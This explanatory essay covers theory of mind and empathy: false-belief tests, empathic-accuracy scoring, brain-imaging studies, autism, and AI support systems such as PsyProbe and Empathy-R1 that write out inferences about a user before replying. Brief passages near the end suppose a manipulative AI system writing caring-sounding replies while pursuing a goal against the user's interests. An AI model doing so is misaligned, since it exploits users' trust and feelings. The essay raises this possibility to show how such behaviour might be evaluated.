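# Theory of mind and empathy in AI systems, and how to measure them in written text

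## What theory of mind and empathy are, and how text is scored

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to other people, and to use them to explain and predict what those people do. Psychologists also call it mentalizing or mindreading. Empathy is used more loosely to mean understanding what someone feels, feeling something similar, or caring how they fare. Researchers disagree about whether empathy needs theory of mind, partly because they use both terms to mean several different things. They can't observe either one directly, so to measure them from the text alone, they must decide what in it counts as evidence.

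Suppose a woman writes to two friends, "Dad rang on my birthday. He wanted to know if I still had his drill." One friend answers, "Ouch, that must have hurt. I'm so sorry." The other answers, "So when you saw his name come up, you thought he'd remembered."

Her message names no feeling, so both friends made a mental-state inference, meaning they concluded from evidence what someone thinks, wants or feels. The first friend attributes only an emotion to her. The second attributes a belief, that her father was ringing about the birthday, which explains why a call about a drill would hurt. The second friend probably pictured the phone lighting up as the woman saw it. Psychologists call this perspective-taking, considering a situation as it appears to another person. The second reply is also riskier, because the inferred belief could be wrong. She might write back that her father has never remembered,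 and that she was annoyed because she returned the drill in March.

### The mental states involved

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes purposes and knowledge to a person it watches. They called such a system of inferences a theory because mental states are not directly observable and because assuming them makes it possible to predict behaviour. They set aside whether the chimpanzee's inferences were accurate or complete. By their definition, a friend who attributes the wrong belief to the woman is still using theory of mind.

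Lists of mental states vary. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) uses seven, taken from a review of research on young children. Beliefs are what a person judges to be true. Desires motivate a person without committing them to anything, whereas intentions are choices that commit them, usually to a concrete action. The woman may want an apology without intending to ask for one. Emotions are feelings, and they can change what a person believes and does. Knowledge is harder to define, and researchers mostly test whether someone understands that another person lacks it, as the father seems not to know what day it is. The other two states are what a person perceives and what they mean by non-literal language such as sarcasm.

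Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024), by Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, reports on a panel of 45 researchers assembled to agree on one. Ninety percent accepted "mentalizing" as the name for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. The paper recommends reserving "theory of mind" for mentalizing that uses everyday psychological knowledge (for example, that people act on their beliefs and that different people believe different things). The panel did not unanimously accept any definition. Two thirds of its members had been using the two terms as strict synonyms, as do Ma and colleagues, so readers of this literature will mostly see "theory of mind" used in the broad sense.

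### A false-belief test, step by step

A true belief makes a poor test. If Sally is right about where her marble is, a child can predict where she will look simply by knowing where the marble is, with no thought of Sally's mind. Psychologists therefore use stories in which someone believes something untrue. The best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, goes back to Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, who adapted an earlier puppet play:

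1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it.
4. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is, and where it was at the beginning.

A child passes by answering "in the basket"; one who answers "in the box" has given their own knowledge instead of Sally's belief. The questions in step 4 are controls. A child who gets them wrong has lost track of the story, so the experimenter can't learn anything from their answer about Sally. Most children pass from about the age of four. Researchers now also give written versions of the test to language models, which are AI models trained to predict text, but the results are disputed.

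Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. *Feeling, caring, knowing* used one picture story to test boys on both kinds. In the story, a boy and a girl have some chocolate to share. While the girl is out of sight, the boy takes it from the fridge and hides it in his bag. The first-order question is where the girl thinks the chocolate is, and the answer is the fridge. The story then reveals that the girl saw him through the window, but he doesn't know she did. The second-order question is where the boy thinks she will look. The answer is still the fridge, although she would actually look in the bag.

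To answer, the participant has to distinguish where the chocolate is, where the girl believes it is, and where the boy believes she believes it is. A guess between the two hiding places is right half the time, so it is important that the researchers also asked for a justification, which earned two points if full, one if partial and none if wrong. In ordinary writing, a second-order inference might be "he probably thinks you believe he forgot on purpose". More nesting is possible, though Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps make people uncomfortable.

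### Understanding, sharing and caring

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". The word now covers several related responses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* sorts them in a way that suits the analysis of text.

Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels and why. The friend who wrote "you thought he'd remembered" showed it, if she was right. Affective empathy is feeling something like what the other person feels, here a small pang at being forgotten, while knowing that the feeling is about their situation. Someone who panics because the crowd around them is panicking, and takes the panic for their own, is experiencing emotional contagion rather than affective empathy.

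Empathic concern, which philosophers often call sympathy, is caring about another person's welfare and being moved to help. It can arise without any shared feeling, since recognizing that someone is in trouble may be enough. Shared feeling can also occur without much concern. People overwhelmed by another's pain can feel personal distress, a self-focused discomfort that leaves little attention for the sufferer.

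The Encyclopedia illustrates how these mix with the funeral of a friend's child. A mourner may catch the sadness in the room, imagine what the parents feel, feel sorry for them, and also fret about having to be there. A letter the mourner wrote that evening could carry traces of all four, and a coder would have trouble separating them.

"Cognitive empathy" is the most contested of these labels. Someone who reads that a stranger has been diagnosed with depression, and infers from general knowledge that the stranger is sad, counts as cognitively empathic even without taking the stranger's point of view. Quesque and colleagues recommend replacing the term with "mentalizing", a change 85% of their panel supported. They keep "empathy" for experiencing another person's feelings while knowing whose they are. Researchers who study text still use the older terms, cognitive and affective empathy.

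### Three different things to measure

Even after choosing which kind of empathy to measure, researchers can measure it at several points in an exchange. In *The empathy cycle*, Barrett-Lennard (1981) described an exchange in which person A responds to something person B has expressed. A resonates inwardly with B, then tries to convey understanding, and B takes in what A has conveyed. Something can be lost at each phase, and Barrett-Lennard expected measures from different phases to correlate moderately at best.

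Expressed empathy is the empathy that coders or models find in the wording of a text. It belongs to A's attempt to convey understanding, and anyone with a coding manual can rate it without consulting either friend or the woman. Perceived empathy is how empathic the recipient, or some other reader, says the reply is, and it belongs to the phase of reception. The woman might well prefer "Ouch, I'm so sorry" to a wrong guess about her father.

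Neither measure shows what the replier felt. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) compared people's scores on two questionnaires about their own empathy with language models' ratings of the empathy expressed in their messages, and found strong evidence that the two were unrelated. Participants tended to assume that because they felt empathy, they had communicated it. The models rated wording, so the result concerns expressed empathy and doesn't show whether recipients would have felt the difference.

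Empathic accuracy is how closely an inference matches what the other person reports having thought or felt. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which the psychologist William Ickes and colleagues developed. Researchers film someone, the target, in conversation. The target then watches the film and, at each stopping point, reports what they were thinking and feeling. A perceiver watches the same film, stops at the same points and writes down a guess about the target's thoughts and feelings. Independent judges compare each guess with the target's report.

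In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, judges gave each guess 0 points for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content, and the researchers divided the points earned by the points possible. Ten guesses that earn 7 of 20 possible points therefore score 35%. The men averaged about 20% when guessing their partners' thoughts, which suggests the task is hard even for people who live with the target.

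Hodges and colleagues report that perceivers rely more on what targets say than on their expressions or gestures, so the method carries over to writing fairly well. The woman has to report what she thought when the phone rang, and she should do so before she reads any reply. If she reports "I thought he'd remembered", the second friend earns two points. If she reports irritation about the drill, that friend earns none, even if the reply sounded perceptive.

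A high score for empathic accuracy does not show that someone is kind. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who reads an opponent to take their money. For this reason, some researchers use the name "inferential accuracy" or "thought-feeling accuracy" instead.

The gap between perceived empathy and accuracy is widest for vague replies. In the theoretical article *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, Riehm (2026) distinguishes the feeling of being understood from an understanding that the other person has stated in a form that can be checked. "You are someone who needs honesty" fits nearly everybody, so hardly anyone can truthfully reject it. Judges can score a statement only if it is specific enough to be wrong. By that standard, the guess about the father is better evidence of understanding than the condolence, whichever the woman preferred.

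### From labels to scores

Most large-scale measurement of text begins with people reading a few hundred or a few thousand sentences or replies and labelling each according to a written rule, such as "attributes a thought or feeling to someone else". A classifier is a model trained on those examples to assign the same labels to new text.

The labels are only useful if two people applying the rule mostly agree, and raw agreement flatters them. Two coders who each mark a tenth of the replies at random will still agree on about 82 of every 100, nearly always because both left the reply unmarked. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

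kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 replies and mark those that give a reason for the other person's feeling. Both mark 20, neither marks 60, and they disagree on the remaining 20, with each coder marking ten that the other didn't. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder marked 30 replies, so by chance they would both mark a reply 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the time and both leave it unmarked 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the time, for a total chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), about 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

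Two further numbers describe how well a classifier reproduces the labels:

precision = cases correctly flagged / all cases flagged

recall = cases correctly flagged / all true cases

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the category is in the text. If 50 of 1,000 sentences attribute a mental state to someone else, the base rate is 5%. A classifier that finds 40 of those 50 has a recall of 80%. If it also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 950, it adds 95 false alarms, so only 40 of its 135 flags are right and its precision is about 30%. With the same error rates on 1,000 sentences of which half qualify, it would flag 400 correctly and 50 wrongly, for a precision of 89%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary emails. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is even more misleading, because a program that never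 flagged anything would be 95% accurate on the first set.

All these figures measure how closely one set of labels matches another. They don't measure construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is named after, because coders can agree perfectly on a rule that misses that ability. Psychologists' own tests have the same problem. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* sets out an argument that a real test of theory of mind must make people represent what is in another person's mind, and do so even when it conflicts with reality or with someone else's view. False-belief stories meet both conditions. Tests that ask people to recognise a mental state from a picture do not, because, as *Mentalising and depression* also points out, someone might label the emotion on a face without working out what the person thinks or why. "That must have hurt" may be the written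 equivalent, since someone who habitually offers sympathy in response to bad news would write it. The guess about the father is harder to produce by habit, but one good guess is weak evidence about the person who made it.

The first difficulty in scoring empathy in text is that datasets label different things. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, examined 18 labelling tasks from nine English-language datasets. In one dataset, the labels are writers' ratings of their own feelings after reading a news story. In another, trained annotators considered six aspects of how a replier sees the other person's situation, then combined them into a single rating. Several tasks label something only related to empathy, such as which emotion a speaker has.

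For every pair of tasks, the researchers trained models on one and then the other to see whether the first helped with the second. How finely a task defined empathy, and how closely its labels followed that definition, predicted the change in performance better than practical features such as the amount of data. Broad single ratings and labels for concepts adjacent to empathy improved performance less often, and reduced it more often, than labels for specific components of empathy. So a classifier's "empathy score" is hard to interpret without knowing who supplied the training labels and what question they were answering.

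## Whether empathy and social interaction require inferring mental states

Kanske (2018) writes in *The social mind* that theories of social life disagree about which mental processes matter most, but agree that empathy and theory of mind are both essential because each gives access to another person's inner states. People often make the stronger claim that empathy and social interaction require theory of mind. Taken strictly, this means that nobody can empathize or interact with others at all without attributing mental states to them. Theory of mind would then be necessary for both, but it would be sufficient for empathy only if working out another person's mental states always led to empathizing with them, which is a separate claim and much harder to believe.

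Cognitive empathy is by definition the successful inference of another's mental state, so theory of mind is necessary for it and, when the inference is right, sufficient. Whether theory of mind is necessary or sufficient for affective empathy, empathic concern or a fitting reply depends on evidence and, more than one might expect, on how these terms are defined.

### Why a fitting reply needs inference

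Imagine that a second woman gets the same birthday call about a drill and writes the same message to her friends. The first woman had thought, as the phone rang, that her father had remembered. The second gave up on birthday calls years ago and is annoyed because she returned the drill in March. "You thought he'd remembered" would comfort the first woman and baffle the second. The argument for necessity generalizes from cases like this:

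1. What a person feels about an event depends on what they believe about it and what they want.
2. The same event, reported in the same words, can therefore leave two people with different feelings.
3. A replier who goes by the event or the words alone will say the same thing to both.
4. So a replier whose answers regularly fit must be responding to what each person believes and wants.

Taking someone's words literally can sometimes lead to the wrong conclusion about their mental state. Kanske, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The interplay of neural networks enabling social interaction*, describe short spoken stories they wrote for an experiment on how empathy and theory of mind affect each other. In one, a man says that he and his partner had always wished for a child and that she has told him she is pregnant, but that all he can think about is that he has just lost his job.

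He doesn't name any unpleasant feeling. Someone who took his message literally would see that he got what he wished for and congratulate him. To reply better, they have to work out why he mentions the job. He presumably believes that a family needs his income and fears that he can't provide it, so the news he hoped for has become frightening. He probably still wants the child, so commiserating about the pregnancy would also be wrong. "What awful timing, when you'd both wanted this for so long" would fit, but writing it depends on inferring a fear he never stated.

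In another story, the narrator has been afraid to break up with a partner who gets very angry, then comes home to a note in which the partner says he is sick of the narrator. The words are cruel, but the narrator is probably relieved. The researchers are still recruiting participants, so these stories illustrate how a feeling can depend on an inference but aren't yet evidence of how often people make that inference correctly.

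The argument applies only to replies that fit regularly, since a single condolence may fit by luck or because nearly everyone in that situation feels much the same. Step 4 also leaves open how the replier finds out what the person believes and wants; the replier could simply ask. No step depends on the replier's own feelings.

Shared feeling can depend on inference too. Jacob (2015), in *Empathy and the Disunity of Vicarious Experiences*, describes an experiment by Lamm and colleagues, who told participants that certain neurological patients felt pain when someone touched them softly but not during surgery. The participants then had their brains scanned while they watched a cotton swab touch a patient's hand or a needle go into it. Regions associated with the unpleasantness of pain responded to the swab but not to the needle. A needle would have hurt the participants themselves, so their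 response depended on what they believed about the patient, not on how the event looked.

Kanske makes a related point about studies of empathy for pain. When participants see someone in pain, regions linked to empathy respond. When they see only a symbol indicating that someone is in pain, regions linked to theory of mind also respond, presumably because participants must infer the pain before they can share it. A written message is more like the symbol, since the reader cannot see the writer.

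### Measuring both abilities in the same people

If affective empathy always worked through theory of mind, one might expect people who are good at inferring mental states to share more of what others feel. In *Dissecting the social brain*, Kanske, Böckler and colleagues (2015) introduced the EmpaToM, a task that measures both affective empathy and theory of mind in one sitting. In each trial, the participant watches a video of about 15 seconds of someone recounting an episode from their life. Some stories are neutral and others distressing, and some of each kind require the participant to infer what the narrator thinks.

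After the video, participants rate their own mood and their compassion for the narrator. They then answer a three-option multiple-choice question about either the narrator's mental state or the facts of the story. The empathy score is the difference between participants' mood ratings after distressing and neutral videos. The theory-of-mind score combines speed and accuracy on the mental-state questions, which are harder than the Sally-Anne test. *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) item analysis of empathy* (Tholen, Trautwein and colleagues, 2020) lists irony, white lies, deception and social blunders among the things participants had to interpret.

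The distressing videos increased activity in a network that includes the anterior insula, a region deep inside the side of the brain. The mental-state questions increased activity in a different network, which includes the lower part of the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear. The strength of a person's brain response in each network predicted their score on the matching ability but not the other. Tholen and colleagues found the same two networks in a second sample of 130 people, and showed that features such as the length of the videos or the complexity of the sentences didn't explain them.

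Kanske, Böckler and colleagues (2016), in *Are strong empathizers better mentalizers?*, then compared 178 individuals and found no correlation between the empathy and theory-of-mind scores. They added two tasks, one in which participants rated their feelings after silent films of people in distress and one in which they judged a scene from someone else's position. A statistical method that groups measures that vary together produced one empathy factor and one theory-of-mind factor. The two factors didn't correlate, although the method allowed them to. Individual differences in brain activity for empathy and theory of mind didn't correlate either.

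This is good evidence against a single underlying talent for understanding people. It is weaker evidence that empathy doesn't require theory of mind, because every participant may have had enough theory of mind to share the narrators' feelings, and having more may have made no difference. The empathy score measures how much worse participants felt. The researchers didn't check whether that resembled what the narrator felt, so someone who felt awful for the wrong reason would still score highly.

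Other measures give different results. *Empathy and Mentalizing of Mental Health Nurses* reports that most correlations between scores on an empathy questionnaire and a mentalizing questionnaire were between 0.35 and 0.66. But both questionnaires rely on self-report, and the empathy questionnaire has a cognitive subscale, so the two partly measure the same thing. *Using a Computer-Based Virtual Environment to Assess Social Cognition in Aging* reports that, in a virtual-reality-style task, participants who thought a character was experiencing more emotion also felt more concerned (a correlation of 0.64), but the accuracy of their inferences was not significantly related to their empathy. Concern may depend more on believing that someone is upset than on being right about it.

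Empathy and theory of mind can affect each other even though they are separate abilities. In the sample of 178, Kanske and colleagues found that during distressing videos, activity in the anterior insula inhibited activity in the temporoparietal junction, and theory-of-mind performance fell. Some of this may be ordinary distraction, because in an earlier sample of 25 people, distressing videos lowered combined performance on factual and mental-state questions. Either way, someone who feels a friend's distress intensely may be less able to work out what the friend is thinking.

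*The good, the bad, and the cringy* (Landmann and Böckler, 2026) extended the task to happy and embarrassing stories. In both main experiments, which had 115 participants in total, distressing stories lowered people's mood less when the stories required inferring the narrator's mental state. People may share a feeling less when they have to infer it. The stories that required inference may also have been milder.

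### Autism, psychopathy and the double empathy problem

Clinical evidence tests more directly whether empathy requires inferring mental states, because it includes people who find one of the two hard. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) contrasts autism with psychopathy. Autistic people, as a group, do worse on theory-of-mind tasks. Their empathy, in the sense of sharing feelings, looks typical once researchers account for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings that often accompanies autism. In psychopathy, theory of mind is intact, but people are less inclined to share what others feel.

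Autistic people, who on average find it harder to infer what others feel, apparently share others' feelings no less than other people do, at least in the situations researchers have studied. This suggests that people don't always need to infer a feeling in order to share it. But many autistic adults pass false-belief tests, so the comparison can't establish that a person with no theory of mind at all would share anyone's feelings. Psychopathy supports a firmer conclusion, that theory of mind isn't sufficient for affective empathy.

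The description of autism as a theory-of-mind deficit is disputed. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012) that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which he called the double empathy problem. Because non-autistic people are the majority, people treat their way of expressing themselves as the standard and blame the misunderstanding on the autistic person.

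One prediction is that autistic people should communicate well with each other. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues had participants pass a story along chains of eight people. All-autistic chains preserved about as much of it as all-non-autistic chains, and mixed chains lost more. Crompton and colleagues' larger experiment with 311 people, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain. It therefore replicated the finding that autistic people can pass on information effectively, but not the finding that mixed chains lose more. Retelling a story is also a narrower skill than working out how someone feels.

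Milton's objection is strongest where the right answer depends on social convention, as with irony or a social blunder, and weaker against the Sally-Anne test, where the answer follows from what Sally saw. It also raises the question of whose reading of a message should count as correct when scoring text. If non-autistic coders decide what an autistic writer must have felt, they could mark down a reply because its author understood the writer better than they did.

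### Sharing and caring without attributing mental states

Emotional contagion is the clearest case of a feeling spreading from one person to another without inference. Jacob describes an experiment in which participants watched a needle go deep into a stranger's right hand. Only muscles in their own right hand responded, as though they were bracing for the needle themselves. He takes this to be contagious pain, which prepares a person for what might happen to their own body and involves no thought about the stranger's mind.

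Whether such cases count against the requirement claim depends on what one calls empathy. For Jacob, a response to pain is empathetic only if it meets five conditions:

- it resembles the other person's pain to some extent
- that person's pain caused it
- it shares the unpleasantness of the pain
- the empathizer ascribes pain to that person
- the empathizer cares about them

The fourth condition makes theory of mind necessary for affective empathy by definition. Singer's definition comes close to doing the same, because it requires people to know that the other person is the source of what they feel. Anyone who accepts these definitions can't present the claim that affective empathy requires theory of mind as a discovery.

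In *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers*, the philosopher Susana Monsó argues that an animal that can recognize behaviour but has no concept of a mental state could still be moved by a moral form of empathy. Her argument challenges the requirement to infer mental states in the case where it seems safest, which is caring. Many psychologists hold that a person can't feel for someone without a view about that person's inner state. On Monsó's account, the animal would need to detect distress behaviour, and some reliable mechanism would have to make that behaviour distressing to it. Its emotion would have to be about the other's behaviour and include an urge to change the situation. The response would also have to track the moral truth "this creature's distress is bad", in the sense that the response would be misguided if that were false, but the animal wouldn't have to be able to think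 this itself.

Monsó gives the example of a dog named Higgins, whose owner Jane is crying on the couch. Higgins becomes upset, comes over, rests his head on her lap and licks her arm. The usual objection is that Higgins only wants to escape an unpleasant stimulus. Monsó replies that Higgins could do that by leaving the room. Instead he approaches, and his distress is directed at Jane's behaviour, so the unpleasantness may be the form his concern takes.

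This account of how concern might exist without theory of mind seems persuasive to me, but it depends on assumptions about what dogs feel that the example can't establish.

Monsó also gives a case showing that concern without mental-state attribution, though it may be real, won't reliably suit the situation. If Jane is crying at the end of *Titanic*, Higgins will comfort her as he would if something bad had happened. His response will be misguided, but he can't tell the two situations apart because the difference lies in what Jane is thinking.

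Another objection accepts that people understand each other's minds but denies that they do so by inference. On direct-perception accounts, a person sees the grief in a friend's face without inferring it from the expression. Jacob poses a dilemma for this view, which Zahavi sets out and answers in *Empathy and direct social perception*. If the expression on the face constitutes the emotion, then emotions are nothing more than behaviour, which few philosophers accept. If it doesn't, then seeing the expression isn't seeing the emotion. Jacob adds that people often need context to tell an expression of disgust from one of pain, which suggests that their access to the emotion is indirect.

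Zahavi replies that perception can be direct and still depend on context. An experienced wine taster detects flavours that a novice misses, and a surgeon recognizes an instrument that a layperson couldn't name. Both rely on background knowledge, yet it would be odd to say that the taster doesn't really taste the wine. Zahavi also doubts Jacob's five conditions. Under them, someone who feels sad for a frightened friend is showing sympathy, but if the friend is sad instead, the same concern apparently becomes empathy because the two feelings now match.

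Some of this disagreement is about words. *Direct perception and simulation* argues that the two accounts give empathy different roles in understanding others, and that at least one version of each is compatible with the other. Harrelson goes further, arguing that important cases of empathy require only a response that is directed at the other person and appropriate to their situation, not matching feelings or an accurate representation of that person.

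The direct-perception account helps little with written text. Zahavi himself contrasts seeing a waterfall with reading about it, and treats seeing as more direct. A reader of the message about the drill can't see the woman's face or hear her voice, and so can learn about her disappointment only from her words and from knowledge about people.

### Where conversation needs inference and where it doesn't

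Much of social life follows scripts. A customer and a barista can complete an order without considering what the other believes, because both know what comes next. People also understand some indirect language by habit. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but it is such a common way to ask for salt that nobody has to work out the speaker's intention.

The meaning of "It's cold in here" is less fixed. To a guest sitting by an open window it is probably a request, and to a landlord it is a complaint. The hearer has to consider what the speaker wants and what the speaker thinks the hearer can do about it. Understanding irony requires more inference. Suppose someone texts "Great jumper" about a jumper they dislike. They are telling a white lie if they want the wearer to believe it, and being ironic if they want the wearer to realize that they think the opposite. The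 words and the sender's opinion of the jumper are the same in both cases, so the wearer can tell which it is only by inferring what the sender wants them to think. Deceiving someone with more than a memorized excuse similarly requires keeping track of what they already know.

People also rely on common ground, the information that they share and know they share. Two old friends can write "See you at the usual place" to each other without any thought. When a newcomer joins their chat, the writer has to notice that the newcomer doesn't know where the usual place is.

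Adults often fail to consider what another person knows. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) had participants hide an object, such as a roll of tape, in a paper bag. A second person, the director, didn't know what was in the bag and gave instructions for moving objects around a set of shelves. When the director asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette tape that both could see, many participants looked at the bag, reached for it or even moved it, although they knew that the director hadn't seen the roll inside. They would have no trouble with the Sally-Anne test, so being able to represent someone else's knowledge didn't guarantee that they would use that ability.

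Paula Rubio-Fernández questioned a common version of this task in *The director task* (2017), arguing that participants can succeed through selective attention, by ignoring whatever the director can't see. Mistakes might then reflect poor attention more than a failure to consider the director's perspective. On either interpretation, people get through conversations without consistently considering each other's beliefs, because misunderstandings are usually easy to repair, as when the director says "no, the other tape".

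Asking someone what they feel is an underrated alternative to inferring it. If a friend asks, "Are you upset about the drill, or that he forgot?", the woman can tell her, and the friend doesn't have to guess. But the woman may not know, may not want to say, or may feel that a friend should have understood without asking. Asking also takes some theory of mind, because the friend has to see that there are two possibilities worth asking about, though it takes less than picking the right one.

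Social interaction requires people to infer mental states only some of the time, especially when others leave their meaning unstated or when interests conflict. Kanske and colleagues suggest that someone in a conflict may come to share an opponent's feelings only after taking the opponent's perspective.

### Understanding without kindness

A manipulator needs theory of mind as much as a friend does. Someone who knows that the woman had hoped her father would remember could write "He did ring, though. Maybe he's finally coming round" to comfort her. Someone who wanted to borrow money from her could write the same thing, having worked out that she is lonely and will be grateful. Both have inferred her state of mind equally well. Researchers who test whether language models can persuade people are therefore testing something related to theory of mind, not kindness.

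People can recognize what others feel without empathizing with them. Psychopathy is a clinical example, in which theory of mind is relatively normal according to Valk et al. (2016). Milder examples are common. Kanske notes that observers can enjoy the suffering of people in a rival group, which they could hardly do without recognizing that suffering.

Understanding does seem to contribute to helping. In one experiment that Kanske describes, activity in the anterior insula and in the temporoparietal junction both predicted how willing people were to help others at a cost to themselves. But Kanske and colleagues put the accuracy of such brain-based predictions at no more than 10 to 15 percent above chance, so motives, habits and circumstances could also matter.

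Even a friend who understands and cares may word a reply badly, and strong feeling can get in the way of helping. Jacob cites evidence that medical practitioners respond less strongly to other people's pain in the brain regions associated with its unpleasantness. Jacob also observes that caring for someone may mean overriding empathy when the pain is necessary for recovery.

### What this implies for a system that may feel nothing

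Nobody has established whether any current AI system feels anything. A language model that feels nothing could still have cognitive empathy, because correctly inferring someone's feelings doesn't require having any. Some philosophers reserve the term for knowing a feeling "from the inside". On their view, such a model would have theory of mind at most, but its inferences could be checked against what the person reports just as well.

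A system without feelings can't have affective empathy or emotional contagion, because both require sharing another person's feelings. A reply such as "my heart aches for you" isn't evidence that a model has feelings, since a model trained on human writing would produce that sentence whether or not it felt anything.

Empathic concern is harder to settle. Monsó's account doesn't help here, because it doesn't require theory of mind but does require emotion, so Higgins has to be distressed. If concern is a feeling for another person, the system has none. If it is a stable tendency to notice that someone is in trouble and act for their benefit, a system could have it without feeling anything. One considerate reply wouldn't demonstrate that tendency, because a manipulative system could write the same reply. Evidence would have to come from the system's behaviour across many situations, including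 those in which the user's interests conflict with another goal it has been given.

A fitting reply requires the least. By the argument from the two women and the drill, the reply only has to depend on what the person believes and wants, which a system could learn by inference or by asking. Developers who have a model infer the user's state before it answers are relying on this dependence. An evaluator can test for it by giving the system the same event twice, once with a sign that the woman thought her father had remembered and once with a sign that she had stopped expecting him to, and checking whether the reply changes in the right way.

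## How AI systems infer a user's state before replying

One way to make a reply depend on what the user believes and wants is to have the system write those down first. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so a line such as "she expected him to remember" can influence the reply. An evaluator can also check the line.

Systems used explicit steps of this kind before ChatGPT. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo et al., 2026) reviews 146 studies of emotional-support systems published between 2020 and May 2024. Earlier researchers mostly trained specialized models and built in separate mechanisms for empathy. One system copied the emotion of the person it was answering. Another tried to take the person's perspective by reasoning about which words pointed to the cause of an emotion. Later studies increasingly relied on general-purpose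 language models, and the systems below prompt such a model to write out its inference.

### Three designs

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *PsyProbe*, describe a Korean-language system for the early phase of counselling, when the counsellor is still finding out what the problem is. PsyProbe sends an ordinary language model a series of prompts, without any extra training. For each message, it works through these steps:

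1. **Evidence.** It copies out phrases that suggest distorted thinking, such as "always" or "my fault". It then sorts evidence into six slots, including what triggered the problem, what keeps it going and how it affects daily life. A slot with no evidence stays empty.
2. **Beliefs.** It notes how the user interprets events, in short phrases that the text directly supports.
3. **Desires.** It notes what the user wants, under the same rule.
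4. **Intent.** It picks one of four labels for what the user needs from this turn: empathic support, a clearer topic or goal, exploration of change, or agreement on next steps.
5. **Next move.** It chooses one or two kinds of response, such as a reflection or an open question. Further prompts propose questions about the emptiest slots and check the draft.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, trained a model to write four layers of analysis before answering long Chinese posts from people seeking help. The layers cover the user's emotions and context (L1), the causes and beliefs behind them (L2), what the user wants from the reply (L3) and a response strategy (L4). The model first learned the format from 200 examples. Another language model wrote the analysis in each example after it was given the human answer. The analyses were therefore after-the-fact explanations, though a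 psychology professional reviewed them.

The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each post, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned one point for containing all four layers in the right format and another if a separate model rated the reply a close enough match to the post. Neither point depended on whether the belief in L2 was correct.

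*PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does reward a model for correct inferences. The model analyses the conversation so far, infers the user's emotional state from the text and sometimes a photograph of their face, and selects a strategy. Annotators marked thousands of these steps as true or false, and a reward model trained on their labels gave half a point for each step it judged correct. On test examples, however, the reward model caught only 30% of the emotion inferences that annotators had marked wrong, so PEER could often reward misreadings of the user. The annotators were also outsiders, so they could judge whether an inference was plausible but could not know what the user had felt.

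### One message through two chains

The table shows how PsyProbe and Empathy-R1 might handle the message "Dad rang on my birthday. He wanted to know if I still had his drill." The entries illustrate the two designs and are not output from either system.

| Step | PsyProbe | Empathy-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence and emotion | "on my birthday"; "if I still had his drill" | L1: hurt, after a birthday call about something else |
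| Belief | Her father rang because of the drill | L2: she thought he had remembered, then realized he hadn't |
| Desire or intent | No stated desire; needs empathic support | L3: wants someone to see why it hurt |
| Next move | Reflection, then an open question | L4: name the disappointed hope, give no advice |
| Reply | "He rang on your birthday, but about the drill. How was that for you?" | "So when you saw his name come up, you thought he'd remembered." |

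The PsyProbe column lacks the belief that explains the hurt because the woman never says she thought her father had remembered. A system that accepts only beliefs the text directly supports will tend to miss what people leave unsaid, so it has to ask. Empathy-R1 can infer the missing belief, but if the writer is the woman who gave up on birthday calls years ago, L2 is wrong and L3 and L4 build on the mistake. Writing the inference down doesn't make such an error less likely, but it does make it easier to find.

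### Whether the written step helps

Park and colleagues had 27 people discuss a personal concern in three chat sessions of up to 20 minutes each: one with PsyProbe, one with a GPT model prompted to follow the psychologist Carl Rogers's principles of empathic counselling, and one with a certified counsellor. The counsellor rated how well each system understood the core issue on a scale from 1 to 5, and PsyProbe averaged 3.37 and the GPT model 1.15. Participants were also more willing to continue with PsyProbe than with the GPT model (1.19 against 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2). But they rated PsyProbe's empathy at 3.84 out of 5, barely above the GPT model's 3.77 and well below the counsellor's 4.52.

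The large difference in understanding is therefore based on one person's judgement. Questions made up 82% of PsyProbe's utterances and 26% of the plain model's, so the counsellor could probably tell the two apart and may have given higher ratings just for asking questions.

The published example dialogues show what PsyProbe's questions can miss. A jobseeker says that, unlike their friends, they haven't found work. PsyProbe asks about triggers, repeated patterns and effects on daily life, and the jobseeker says that studying sometimes goes badly. The counsellor asks what the jobseeker studied at university and learns that they trained as an engineer and now have to learn accounting from the basics, which explains much more of the strain. The counsellor also sums up at the end and asks whether the summary is right, which PsyProbe's steps don't require.

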